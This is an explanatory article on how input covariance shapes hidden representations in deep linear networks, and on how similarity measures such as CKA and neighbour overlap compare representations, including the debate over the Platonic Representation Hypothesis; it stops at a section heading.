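# Hidden representations in deep linear networks: how the input covariance shapes them and when separate networks learn the same ones

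## Linear networks, covariance matrices and the comparison of representations

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights and then, in ordinary networks, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear functions, so its matrices can be multiplied together into a single matrix that computes the same output. The model is interesting because of its intermediate, or hidden, layers. The numbers at a hidden layer form a representation of the input, and in a linear network one can often work out exactly both that representation and the course of training that leads to it.

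A hidden representation depends on both the task and how the inputs vary. Real inputs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the input covariance matrix describes this variation. How much of a hidden layer comes from the covariance and how much from the task helps determine whether two separately trained networks learn the same representation, since they may share their inputs, their task, or both.

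Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models such as deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, simple systems that give intuition for much larger classes. In their view, the comparison fits deep linear networks because these networks share several hallmarks of ordinary deep learning, including abrupt transitions during training and a strong dependence on the starting weights.

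### The network and its error

Let x be an input, a column of Ni numbers, and y the target output, a column of No numbers. A two-layer linear network computes

ŷ = W2W1x,

where W1 has Nh rows and Ni columns, and W2 has No rows and Nh columns. The hidden activity is h = W1x, a column of Nh numbers, one for each hidden unit; Nh is the width of the layer. "Two-layer" counts weight matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, count layers of units instead and speak of the same object as a three-layer network. With L matrices the network computes ŷ = WL···W2W1x.

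The training data are P pairs of inputs and targets. Stack the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the targets as the columns of Y. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

E = (1/2P) Σₙ ‖yₙ − W2W1xₙ‖².

Two matrices summarise the data. The input covariance, Σx = XXᵀ/P, contains the average product of each pair of input coordinates. The input-output covariance, Σyx = YXᵀ/P, contains the average product of each target coordinate with each input coordinate. The inputs have zero mean throughout, so the diagonal of Σx contains the variances of the input coordinates and the other entries contain their covariances.

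These two matrices are all that matters to training. Write W for the product W2W1 and multiply out the square:

E = ½ tr(Σy) − tr(WΣyxᵀ) + ½ tr(WΣxWᵀ).

Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and Σy = YYᵀ/P does not depend on the weights. Training from the same initial weights therefore proceeds identically on any two data sets with the same Σx and Σyx, even if their individual examples differ.

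Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives WΣx = Σyx. If the inputs vary in every direction, Σx has an inverse and the only solution is the least-squares map W* = ΣyxΣx⁻¹. If the inputs do not vary in some directions, the data do not determine how the map acts along them. The usual choice is then W* = ΣyxΣx⁺, where the pseudo-inverse Σx⁺ inverts Σx along the directions in which the inputs vary and is zero along the rest. Of all the maps that minimise the error, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

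Gradient descent reaches such a solution by repeated small steps, each in the direction in which the error falls fastest. In the limit of infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow, a pair of differential equations:

dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(Σyx − W2W1Σx)

dW2/dt = (Σyx − W2W1Σx)W1ᵀ

The bracket is the part of the input-output covariance that the network does not yet account for. These formulas average over examples, while Saxe and his co-authors sum over them, which changes only the unit of time. In a deeper network, the product of all the weight matrices replaces W2W1 in the bracket. In the equation for each matrix, the bracket is multiplied on the left by the transposes of the matrices above that matrix and on the right by the transposes of those below it.

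### A running example

An example dataset has four inputs, A = (2, 1), B = (2, −1), C = (−2, 1) and D = (−2, −1). Their mean is zero, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their covariance matrix is therefore Σx = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The task is to copy the first coordinate and triple the second, so the target map is diag(1, 3). The input covariance is Σx = diag(4, 1), so the input-output covariance is Σyx = diag(1, 3) diag(4, 1) = diag(4, 3). Multiplying Σyx by Σx⁻¹ recovers the target map.

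The target for A is (2, 3), and the targets for the other three follow the same pattern of signs, so the output variances are 4 and 9. The first direction has the larger variance at the input, where the ratio is 4:1, but the second has the larger variance at the output, where the ratio is 4:9. Because of this difference, the variance ratio at the hidden layer will show whether the inputs or the task had the stronger influence.

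### Why two matrices are harder to train than one

With a single matrix W the squared error is convex, a bowl without false bottoms, and gradient flow is a linear equation. Splitting W into W2W1 leaves the set of computable maps unchanged, provided the hidden layer is wide enough, but destroys both properties. The smallest case already shows it. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, work through a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the error is

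E = ½(σ − w1w2)²

for a target value σ > 0. The weights w1 = w2 = √σ give zero error, and so do w1 = w2 = −√σ. Halfway between these two points lies the origin, where the error is σ²/2. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this one is not convex. The origin is a saddle: the error falls along the line w1 = w2 and rises along the line w1 = −w2.

The dynamics also change, because gradient flow gives dw1/dt = w2(σ − w1w2), and the same with the indices exchanged, so each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. If σ = 1 and both weights start at 0.01, the product w1w2 initially grows at a rate of about 0.0002, although nearly all of the error remains. A single weight with the same starting output would grow at a rate of about 1. Small initial weights therefore produce a long plateau, even though the model's output is linear in its input.

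In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) draw on Laurent and Brecht's theorem that every local minimum is global if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They add that this alone does not guarantee convergence, because saddle points remain.

Splitting the map into two layers does create many minima with the same error. In the one-unit network, every point on the curve w1w2 = σ has zero error. In general, for any invertible Nh by Nh matrix A, replacing W1 with AW1 and W2 with W2A⁻¹ leaves the product W2W1 unchanged but changes the hidden activity from h to Ah. The two networks have the same error, so the hidden representation must depend on something besides the error, such as the starting weights, the path of training or a penalty on large weights.

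### Singular values and whitening

Most exact results about these networks use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the non-negative singular values. Every linear map therefore takes a set of perpendicular input directions, scales each by its singular value, and maps them onto a set of perpendicular output directions.

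The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (2√2, 0) and the unit vector (−1, 1)/√2 to (0, √2). Its singular values are 2√2 and √2, its input directions are the two diagonals of the plane, and its output directions are the axes. It maps the unit circle to an ellipse with half-axes 2√2 and √2. A diagonal matrix with positive entries, such as Σyx = diag(4, 3) in the running example, scales the coordinate axes without turning them, so the axes are the singular directions on both sides and the diagonal entries are the singular values.

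The singular value decomposition of Σyx breaks a task into independent pieces, or modes. Each mode pairs one input direction with one output direction, and its singular value measures how strongly the two vary together. For Σx, which is symmetric, the decomposition gives the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs' variations are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

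The two sets of directions may disagree, which makes the gradient-flow equations hard to solve. Whitening removes this difficulty by replacing each input x with Σx^(−1/2)x, which rescales every direction to variance 1 and so makes the covariance the identity matrix I. In the running example, whitening halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the four inputs become the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli assume whitened inputs in their solution, and note that Σyx then contains all the information about the data that learning uses. They describe the general outcome as an interplay between Σx and Σyx. Because whitening fixes Σx at I, a theory of whitened inputs can explain little about the effect of the input covariance.

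### The table of similarities

Comparing two hidden layers unit by unit makes little sense, since the numbering of the units is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width. A more useful comparison asks which inputs a layer treats as alike. Let H = W1X be the matrix whose columns are the hidden activities for all P inputs. The representational similarity matrix is

HᵀH = XᵀW1ᵀW1X,

a table with P rows and P columns that holds the inner product of the hidden activities for every pair of inputs. A large positive entry means that the two activity vectors are long and point in similar directions.

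This table depends on the weights only through W1ᵀW1. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection with QᵀQ = I, then replacing W1 with QW1 gives W1ᵀQᵀQW1 = W1ᵀW1, so the table stays the same even though every unit's activity may change. Renumbering the units is a special case of this. Conversely, two first-layer matrices of the same size with the same W1ᵀW1 differ only by such a rotation or reflection.

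Two networks for the running example show what the table can reveal. The first has W1 = I and W2 = diag(1, 3), so it does all its work in the second layer. The other has W1 = diag(1, 3) and W2 = I, and does it all in the first. Both compute the target map perfectly. The similarities of input A to all four inputs are:

| First-layer weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 = I | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
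| W1 = diag(1, 3) | 13 | −5 | 5 | −13 |

When W1 = I, A's nearest neighbour in the hidden layer is B, which shares its first coordinate, but when W1 = diag(1, 3), it is C, which shares its second. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns hidden activity. They warn that models with similar outputs may have different representations. This is true of the two networks here, which give the same output for every possible input even though A's nearest neighbour differs.

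The nonzero eigenvalues of the input similarity table XᵀX, known as the Gram matrix, are those of the covariance matrix Σx multiplied by P. To see why, suppose v is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that XXᵀv = λv. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives (XᵀX)(Xᵀv) = λ(Xᵀv), so Xᵀv is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. The same argument works in the other direction, and XXᵀ is P times Σx. In the example, variances of 4 and 1 give Gram matrix eigenvalues of 16 and 4, and the other two eigenvalues of the four-by-four table are zero. Likewise, HᵀH shares its nonzero eigenvalues with P times the hidden covariance W1ΣxW1ᵀ.

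For wide networks, researchers usually divide these tables by the number of coordinates so that the entries converge as the width grows. The input kernel is then Kx = XᵀX/Ni, and the feature kernel is HᵀH/Nh.

### Scoring the match between two tables

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, reduces the comparison of two similarity tables to one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the study of neural networks; with plain inner products it coincides with the RV coefficient, which statisticians have had since 1976. Let K and K′ be the two tables. First centre each one by forming K̄ = CKC, where C = I − 11ᵀ/P and 1 is a column of ones. This has the same effect as subtracting the mean activity from every column of H. Then read each centred table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between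 the lists:

CKA = tr(K̄K̄′) / (‖K̄‖ ‖K̄′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the centred tables match up to a positive factor.

Kornblith and his co-authors also write the score in terms of eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors uᵢ of one centred table, and μⱼ and vⱼ of the other:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

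Directions with large variance thus dominate the score. If the tables share their eigenvectors, the score depends only on their eigenvalues. The two networks above meet this condition. Their hidden variances are (4, 1) and (4, 9), so their score is (4·4 + 1·9)/(√17·√97), or about 0.62. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard estimator can inflate scores when there are few inputs.

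Rotating the hidden layer does not change CKA, because it does not change the tables. Rescaling the whole layer does not change CKA either, because a cosine does not depend on scale. Stretching one hidden direction relative to another can change CKA, and researchers disagreed about whether it should. Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a good measure should be unaffected by any invertible linear map of the hidden layer, since the next layer can always undo it. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the best-correlated combinations of units in two layers, has this property.

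Suppose two layers have equal width, with at least as many units as there are inputs, and each layer's P activity vectors, one per input, are linearly independent. Kornblith's group proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps must then give both layers the same score when they are compared with any given representation, whatever either layer has learned. This is because each layer's activity vectors can be extended to a basis of the hidden space. Some invertible matrix maps one basis to the other, and therefore maps one representation exactly onto the other.

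In a linear network, if W1 and W1′ are both invertible, then H′ = W1′W1⁻¹H, so the two hidden layers are related by an invertible linear map regardless of the number of inputs. A comparison that ignores such maps would therefore treat the two networks in the table as identical.

Training dynamics give another reason to treat hidden representations as equivalent only up to rotation. If the initial weights W1 and W2 are replaced with QW1 and W2Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation, both sides of the gradient-flow equations rotate together, so the trajectory is the same up to that rotation. Wendin and Altafini prove this for any depth. The result fails for a general invertible matrix A because A differs from the transpose of its inverse, so the two trajectories do not stay related by A.

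Experiments strongly favored CKA on image classifiers, but the results on Transformers were mixed. Kornblith and his colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random weights, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in each of the other networks. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while canonical correlation analysis did so 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how the correlations were averaged. On Transformers, the design behind today's language models, the better version of canonical correlation analysis beat linear CKA at three of the four points they compared in each layer. That test used 75,804 word tokens, far more than the number of units in any layer, so the theorem did not apply.

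In the running example, the ratio of the two hidden variances describes the hidden layer, as long as the layer keeps the two input directions perpendicular. If W1 = diag(p, q), the hidden variances are 4p² and q², and W2 = diag(1/p, 3/q) reproduces the target map exactly for any nonzero p and q. The ratio is 4:1 at the input and 4:9 at the output. What is it in the hidden layer after training?

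## Similarity that comes from the inputs alone

Before training, the ratio of the hidden variances in the running example is about 4:1, as it is at the input. On average, random weights stretch all input directions equally and so carry the input covariance into the hidden layer unchanged. The hidden representations of two untrained networks therefore resemble each other because both resemble the inputs. The same effect can raise the similarity score of two trained networks, which makes it hard to tell how much of their similarity comes from learning.

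### One random layer

Suppose the entries of W1 are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/Ni, and let N be the width of the hidden layer. Each entry of W1ᵀW1 is the inner product of two columns of W1. The squared length of a column averages N/Ni, and the inner product of two different columns averages zero, so the mean of W1ᵀW1 is N/Ni times the identity matrix. The mean of the feature kernel HᵀH/N is therefore XᵀX/Ni, which is the input kernel Kx.

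A single network's deviation from this average shrinks as 1/√N. With 100 hidden units, the variance ratio in the running example typically differs from 4:1 by about a fifth.

To compute the CKA score between two such networks, let M = (Ni/N)W1ᵀW1, which averages to the identity, and let M′ be the corresponding matrix for the other network. CKA ignores overall scale, so we can use XᵀMX as the first network's similarity table. The inputs have zero mean, so the hidden activities do too, and centring has no effect. The numerator of CKA is then P² tr(MΣxM′Σx), and since M and M′ are independent, it averages to P² tr(Σx²).

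The denominator involves P² tr(MΣxMΣx), with the same random matrix in both places. M is the average of N matrices ggᵀ, one for each hidden unit, where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Multiplying out gives N² terms. Each of the N(N − 1) terms with two different units averages to tr(Σx²), and each of the N terms that pair a unit with itself averages to (tr Σx)² + 2 tr(Σx²). Adding them up and dividing by N² gives

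average of tr(MΣxMΣx) = [(N + 1) tr(Σx²) + (tr Σx)²] / N.

This is the second moment of a Wishart matrix, the statistical name for a product such as W1ᵀW1 with Gaussian W1. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator yields

CKA ≈ N / (N + 1 + D), where D = (tr Σx)² / tr(Σx²).

The result is an estimate because a ratio of averages differs somewhat from the average of a ratio. D, the effective dimension of the inputs, equals n if the inputs vary equally in n directions and not at all in others, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. In the running example, D is 25/17, or about 1.5.

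For two untrained networks with 100 hidden units, the estimate is about 0.33 when the effective dimension is 200 and about 0.94 when it is 5, so the same pair could score low on one set of evaluation inputs and high on another. For the running example, the estimate is 0.98.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) gives a more general approximation for scores computed from a limited number of units. In this approximation, too, the measured score falls as the effective dimension grows relative to the number of units. For Gaussian layers, it reduces to the formula above.

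Adding more random layers leaves the average table unchanged, but each layer adds a random distortion. The score between two untrained networks therefore falls with depth, and stays near 1 only if the width is large compared with the number of layers times the effective dimension. The distortions vanish at infinite width, and the theory of feature kernels starts from this limit.

### Untrained networks in practice

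Image classifiers show the same effect. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding large Gaussian noise to all the weights of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a copy trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although they should have had much more in common.

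To correct for this, they subtract from each hidden similarity table the best-fitting multiple of the input table, then compare what remains. This lowered the score of the random pair to 0.43 and that of the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. This example used only twenty inputs, and the results were more mixed in a larger test, where Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made, and all of them with the corrected score. From the fifth block on, both scores failed almost completely. The correction also discards any learned structure that happens to resemble the input table.

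Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three networks of the same design: one that had learned to classify photographs, one that had memorised random labels for the same photographs, and one that was untrained. Across five random seeds, the early layers of the first network had high CKA with those of the other two. But their filters, the small patterns of weights that a layer applies across an image, were drastically different, and their features were not equally useful for classification. High CKA between early layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

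Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can easily change when a network's behaviour does not. They retrained a classifier with 85.9% accuracy to raise the CKA between all its layers, and in a separate run to lower it, and accuracy stayed at 85.5% and 85.4% respectively. They also proved that moving a single activity vector far from the rest can bring the CKA between a layer's original and altered activity close to zero. An outlier among the inputs, by contrast, raises the CKA between two untrained linear networks. It puts nearly all the variance in one direction, so the effective dimension falls towards 1 and the estimated score rises towards N/(N + 2), whatever the other inputs are.

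A similar effect may explain reports that untrained networks can match trained ones as models of the visual cortex. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result in the first visual area to a choice of normalisation. Without the standard normalisation, the overall strength of the response to each image dominated the similarity tables, especially in the untrained network. In a second dataset, from eight people, the untrained network never outperformed the trained one with the standard normalisation.

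Several studies have used untrained networks as a baseline for what training adds. A common measure is neighbour overlap, the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations share. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that two untrained vision networks of the same design shared on average 83% of their ten nearest neighbours, and two from different families about 54%. The overlap between trained and untrained networks was close to zero. Training had therefore replaced the initial neighbourhoods almost entirely, so any neighbours that trained networks share are unlikely to be left over from initialisation.

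*The Platonic Defense* (2026) found that trained models aligned 30 to 100 times more strongly than untrained ones, and concluded that learning explains the effect. Such ratios cannot hold for networks like those in *To Align or Not To Align*, because their untrained overlap is already 54% and would reach 100% before it doubled. The untrained baseline evidently varies widely with the networks, inputs and measure, so each study needs to compute its own.

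*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 network designs. These networks shared some structure, which the paper links to the statistics of the images, but that structure differed strongly from the dimensions shared by 162 trained models.

### Equivalent networks with different tables

The evaluation inputs can also make networks look different when they perform the same task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, using inputs spread evenly around a circle. Their simplest network has four hidden units, whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, so the network is nonlinear.

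Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not change how well the network can encode the circle, because a linear readout can still recover every input exactly. But it does change the similarity table. For two inputs at right angles, the inner product of the hidden activities is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. The inputs are symmetric under rotation, so the task does not favor any angle.

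Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that reproduce their own input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The angle was almost uncorrelated with the reconstruction error (0.03).

The effect is largest when few units cover the circle. In the simple model, the similarity of two inputs can vary by 0.5 with four units but by only about 0.025 with sixteen. Larger networks can still show the effect, because training sometimes merged their units into four groups. Cui and colleagues' correction does not remove it in general either.

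### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The shared-input effect has less influence on comparisons between image models and language models, since one model receives pixels and the other words. These comparisons are also the best-known evidence that large networks come to represent the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

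To test the idea, they gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how many nearest neighbours the two had in common. The overlap grew as the models became more capable. They saw only a very weak trend with CKA.

They also offered a mechanism based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish pairs of items that occur together from random pairs. If nothing limits the model, the usual objectives are lowest when the inner product of two representations equals the pair's pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two items occur together and how often they would by chance. If images and captions record the same events, models of both should arrive at the same table of similarities. Simon and colleagues also cite proofs that representations agree at the optimum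 of several kinds of training objective, given suitable assumptions about how the data arise.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, accept that representations align but doubt this explanation. How often items occur together may differ between training sets. The table would also have to cover billions of items, while representations have at most a few thousand coordinates, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that a representation that small could reproduce it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more philosophical objection that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

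In their own account, Bangachev and colleagues give a large role to the data on which a study compares models. The models differ in training and design, but they are all evaluated on the same items. The researchers suggest that each item has a small set of attributes, that models encode these attributes approximately linearly, and that model-specific biases and noise obscure them.

To test the part about noise, they gave common English words to language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They measured neighbour overlap in successive windows of 500 words, in order of decreasing frequency. Overlap fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with one over the square root of frequency, as expected if a model's error shrinks as it sees more examples. The trend held within a single part of speech and among words that every model processed as one unit.

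The choice of evaluation inputs matters here for a different reason than in an untrained network. Frequent words plausibly score higher because the models have learned them better, so the frequency effect supports the view that learning produces alignment. Two studies of the same models could therefore also report different degrees of convergence just because they used different words.

Two more experiments, on 30 representations of captioned images, support the other parts of the account. Subtracting each model's mean activity and rescaling raised the overlap for every pair of models, which suggests that part of the difference between models is a simple offset. Overlap usually rose again when Bangachev and colleagues replaced the representations with sparse ones, with only a few features active for each item. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading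 models of 2026.

### Corrections for width, depth and distance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested whether the growth in similarity could come from the size of the models instead. Larger models are usually wider, and with a limited number of inputs, greater width can raise CKA even between unrelated representations. They also have more layers, and studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

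The chance level of CKA again depends on effective dimension. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average when one shuffles the inputs of one network at random:

chance CKA = √(D₁D₂) / (P − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two hidden representations. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.005 if both dimensions are 5, and about 0.2 if both are 200. A high effective dimension thus raises the score of unrelated representations, although it lowers the score of two untrained networks that receive the same inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on the representations at all. It is k/(P − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

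One can correct the CKA estimator itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared unrelated random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly indicated no similarity.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses a more general method that also accounts for the search over layers. The method shuffles the pairing of images and captions many times, repeats the whole search each time, and sets a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time. A score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

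The study applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed at about 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

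Shuffling does not correct for similarity that comes from the inputs, because it breaks every link between the two sets of items, including any that existed before training. Two untrained networks with 100 units and a shared set of inputs of effective dimension 5 would score about 0.94, far above the chance level. This is less of a concern with images and captions, but only an untrained or input-only baseline can measure how much of the similarity existed before training.

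*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Aristotelian comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two representations' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

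They used the same 204 pairs of models and the same kind of calibration. Every pair scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model capability. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link if the two representations disagreed about its length, with a tolerance τ that set how strict the comparison was. A 10% disagreement reduces a link's weight to 0.91 when τ is 1, to 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost to zero when τ is 0.01. The average scores fell at nearly the same rate:

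| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap retained | Spanning-tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The score had to fall somewhat, because the weights can only reduce it. The more informative result is that its upward trend with capability also flattened as the comparison became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

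Shi and colleagues question both revisions. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their vision and language models these made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The spanning-tree result may therefore mostly reflect neighbour overlap, which would leave little evidence of global agreement.

Shi and colleagues argue against the Aristotelian result that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers with the largest effective dimension, and it can grow faster with model size than the score does. In one family of language models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the data as Huh's group had, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration.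 This evidence leaves open whether models also converge in their overall geometry.

Neighbour overlap has its own weakness, because it depends on how many items a study includes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used collections of up to 15 million captioned images. In larger collections, an item's nearest neighbour was closer in both the image model and the language model, but it was often no longer the same item in both. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this decline in overlap to the size of the collection. The ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger collection, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly constant. Models may therefore share broad groups of similar items but differ in which item is closest within a group.

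Much of the dispute is about what it means for two representations to be the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that anyone making a claim about representations should state which transformations leave a representation essentially unchanged, and they apply the same argument to the Platonic hypothesis. In deep linear networks, one can state these transformations exactly and prove when training makes representations agree, including a case where they align perfectly. Bangachev and colleagues suspect that such networks are too simple to explain alignment in models used in practice.

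## Which hidden representations can solve a task

The second layer can undo any invertible change to the first, so a network can solve the running example with any ratio of hidden variances. Braun and colleagues derived the solution manifold, their term for the set of all weights that solve a given task. They also asked which further requirements would single out one representation.

This set contains every local minimum of the error, by a theorem in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017). For two layers, the proof uses G, the derivative of the error with respect to the product W2W1. At a local minimum, W2ᵀG and GW1ᵀ are both zero. If W1 sends no input direction to zero, then GW1ᵀ = 0 implies that G is zero. Since the error is convex in the product, no other product gives a lower error.

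Suppose that W1 does send some input direction to zero, and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Then some hidden direction u is never active. Adding a small multiple of wuᵀ to W2, for any output vector w, leaves the function unchanged, so the new weights are also a local minimum and the new W2 must satisfy W2ᵀG = 0. Subtracting the old condition from the new one leaves uwᵀG = 0 for every w, so G is again zero. If the output is narrower than the input, the same argument applies to the transposed network.

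The theorem requires the error to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give an example of a convex but non-differentiable error for which a two-layer network has false minima.

### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved directions

Invertible changes to the hidden layer do not generate the whole solution manifold if the inputs vary in more directions than the task needs. Braun and colleagues therefore divide the input space into three parts. Relevant directions affect the fitted output, irrelevant directions vary in the data but do not affect that output, and unobserved directions do not vary in the data. If the task in the running example were only to copy the first coordinate, the first direction would be relevant and the second irrelevant. A third coordinate that was zero in every input would be unobserved.

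Write the least-squares map as W* = USVᵀ, keeping only its r nonzero singular values. The columns of V span the relevant directions. Let Pᵢ be the projection onto the irrelevant directions and Pᵤ the projection onto the unobserved ones. Every solution then has the form

W1 = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ1Pᵢ + Γ2Pᵤ

W2 = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ3(I − HH⁺).

The terms Q√S Vᵀ and U√S Q⁺ together solve the task, and Braun and colleagues call them the core. Q can be any matrix with Nh rows and r linearly independent columns, so it can rotate, stretch or skew the relevant part of the representation. The readout reverses this because Q⁺Q is the identity, so the product of the two terms is USVᵀ.

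Γ1Pᵢ produces hidden activity from irrelevant inputs. Γ2Pᵤ contains the weights on unobserved input directions, and Γ3(I − HH⁺) contains the readout weights from hidden directions that no training input activates. The training data cannot constrain either of these last two terms.

Ψ cancels interference. Suppose the task is to copy x1, and the two hidden units compute x1 + x2 and x2. The first unit includes the irrelevant coordinate x2, but the readout can recover x1 by subtracting the second unit from the first. Ψ is the weight of −1 that this subtraction places on the second unit.

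Such a correction does not always exist. Braun and colleagues require that irrelevant inputs occupy at least as many hidden dimensions outside the core as inside it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the two units compute x1 + x2 and x3, where x3 is another irrelevant coordinate, the condition holds, but no readout can recover x1. A correction exists exactly when the first layer gives different hidden representations to any two combinations of training inputs that need different outputs.

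### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues distinguish four families within the solution manifold:

| Family | Requirement | Similarity matrix HᵀH |
|---|---|---|
| General | W2W1Σx = Σyx | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | a general solution with the smallest ‖W2W1‖² | nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | a general solution with the smallest ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² | ONOᵀ |
| Minimum weight-norm | a general solution with the smallest ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | XᵀVSVᵀX |

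Braun and colleagues illustrate the families with a network that has two inputs, one hidden unit, one output and a single training example. The first-layer weights are a and b, and the readout weight is c. If the input is (2, 0) and the target is 4, the error is zero whenever ac = 2. Because the second input is zero, b can take any value, so the general solutions form a curved surface in the three-dimensional weight space.

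The least-squares solutions are the curve on this surface where b = 0. The minimum representation-norm solutions have a = 1 and c = 2, which makes the hidden activity equal to the readout weight. They form a straight line because b can take any value. The minimum weight-norm solution is the single point a = c = √2, b = 0. (Flipping the signs of all three weights gives a mirror image of each set.) Minimum weight-norm solutions are thus always least-squares solutions, but minimum representation-norm solutions need not be.

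General and least-squares solutions differ only in unobserved directions, so they allow the same hidden representations of the training data. To show how much these representations can vary, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items arranged in a binary tree. The inputs were random vectors, and the 31 outputs recorded which branches each item belonged to. They found a solution in which the hidden activities of the items traced the outline of an elephant. They call the representations in these two families task-agnostic, because the similarity matrix depends on which solution the network has. They call those in the other two families task-specific, because the training data determine the similarity matrix completely.

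### Where the input covariance enters

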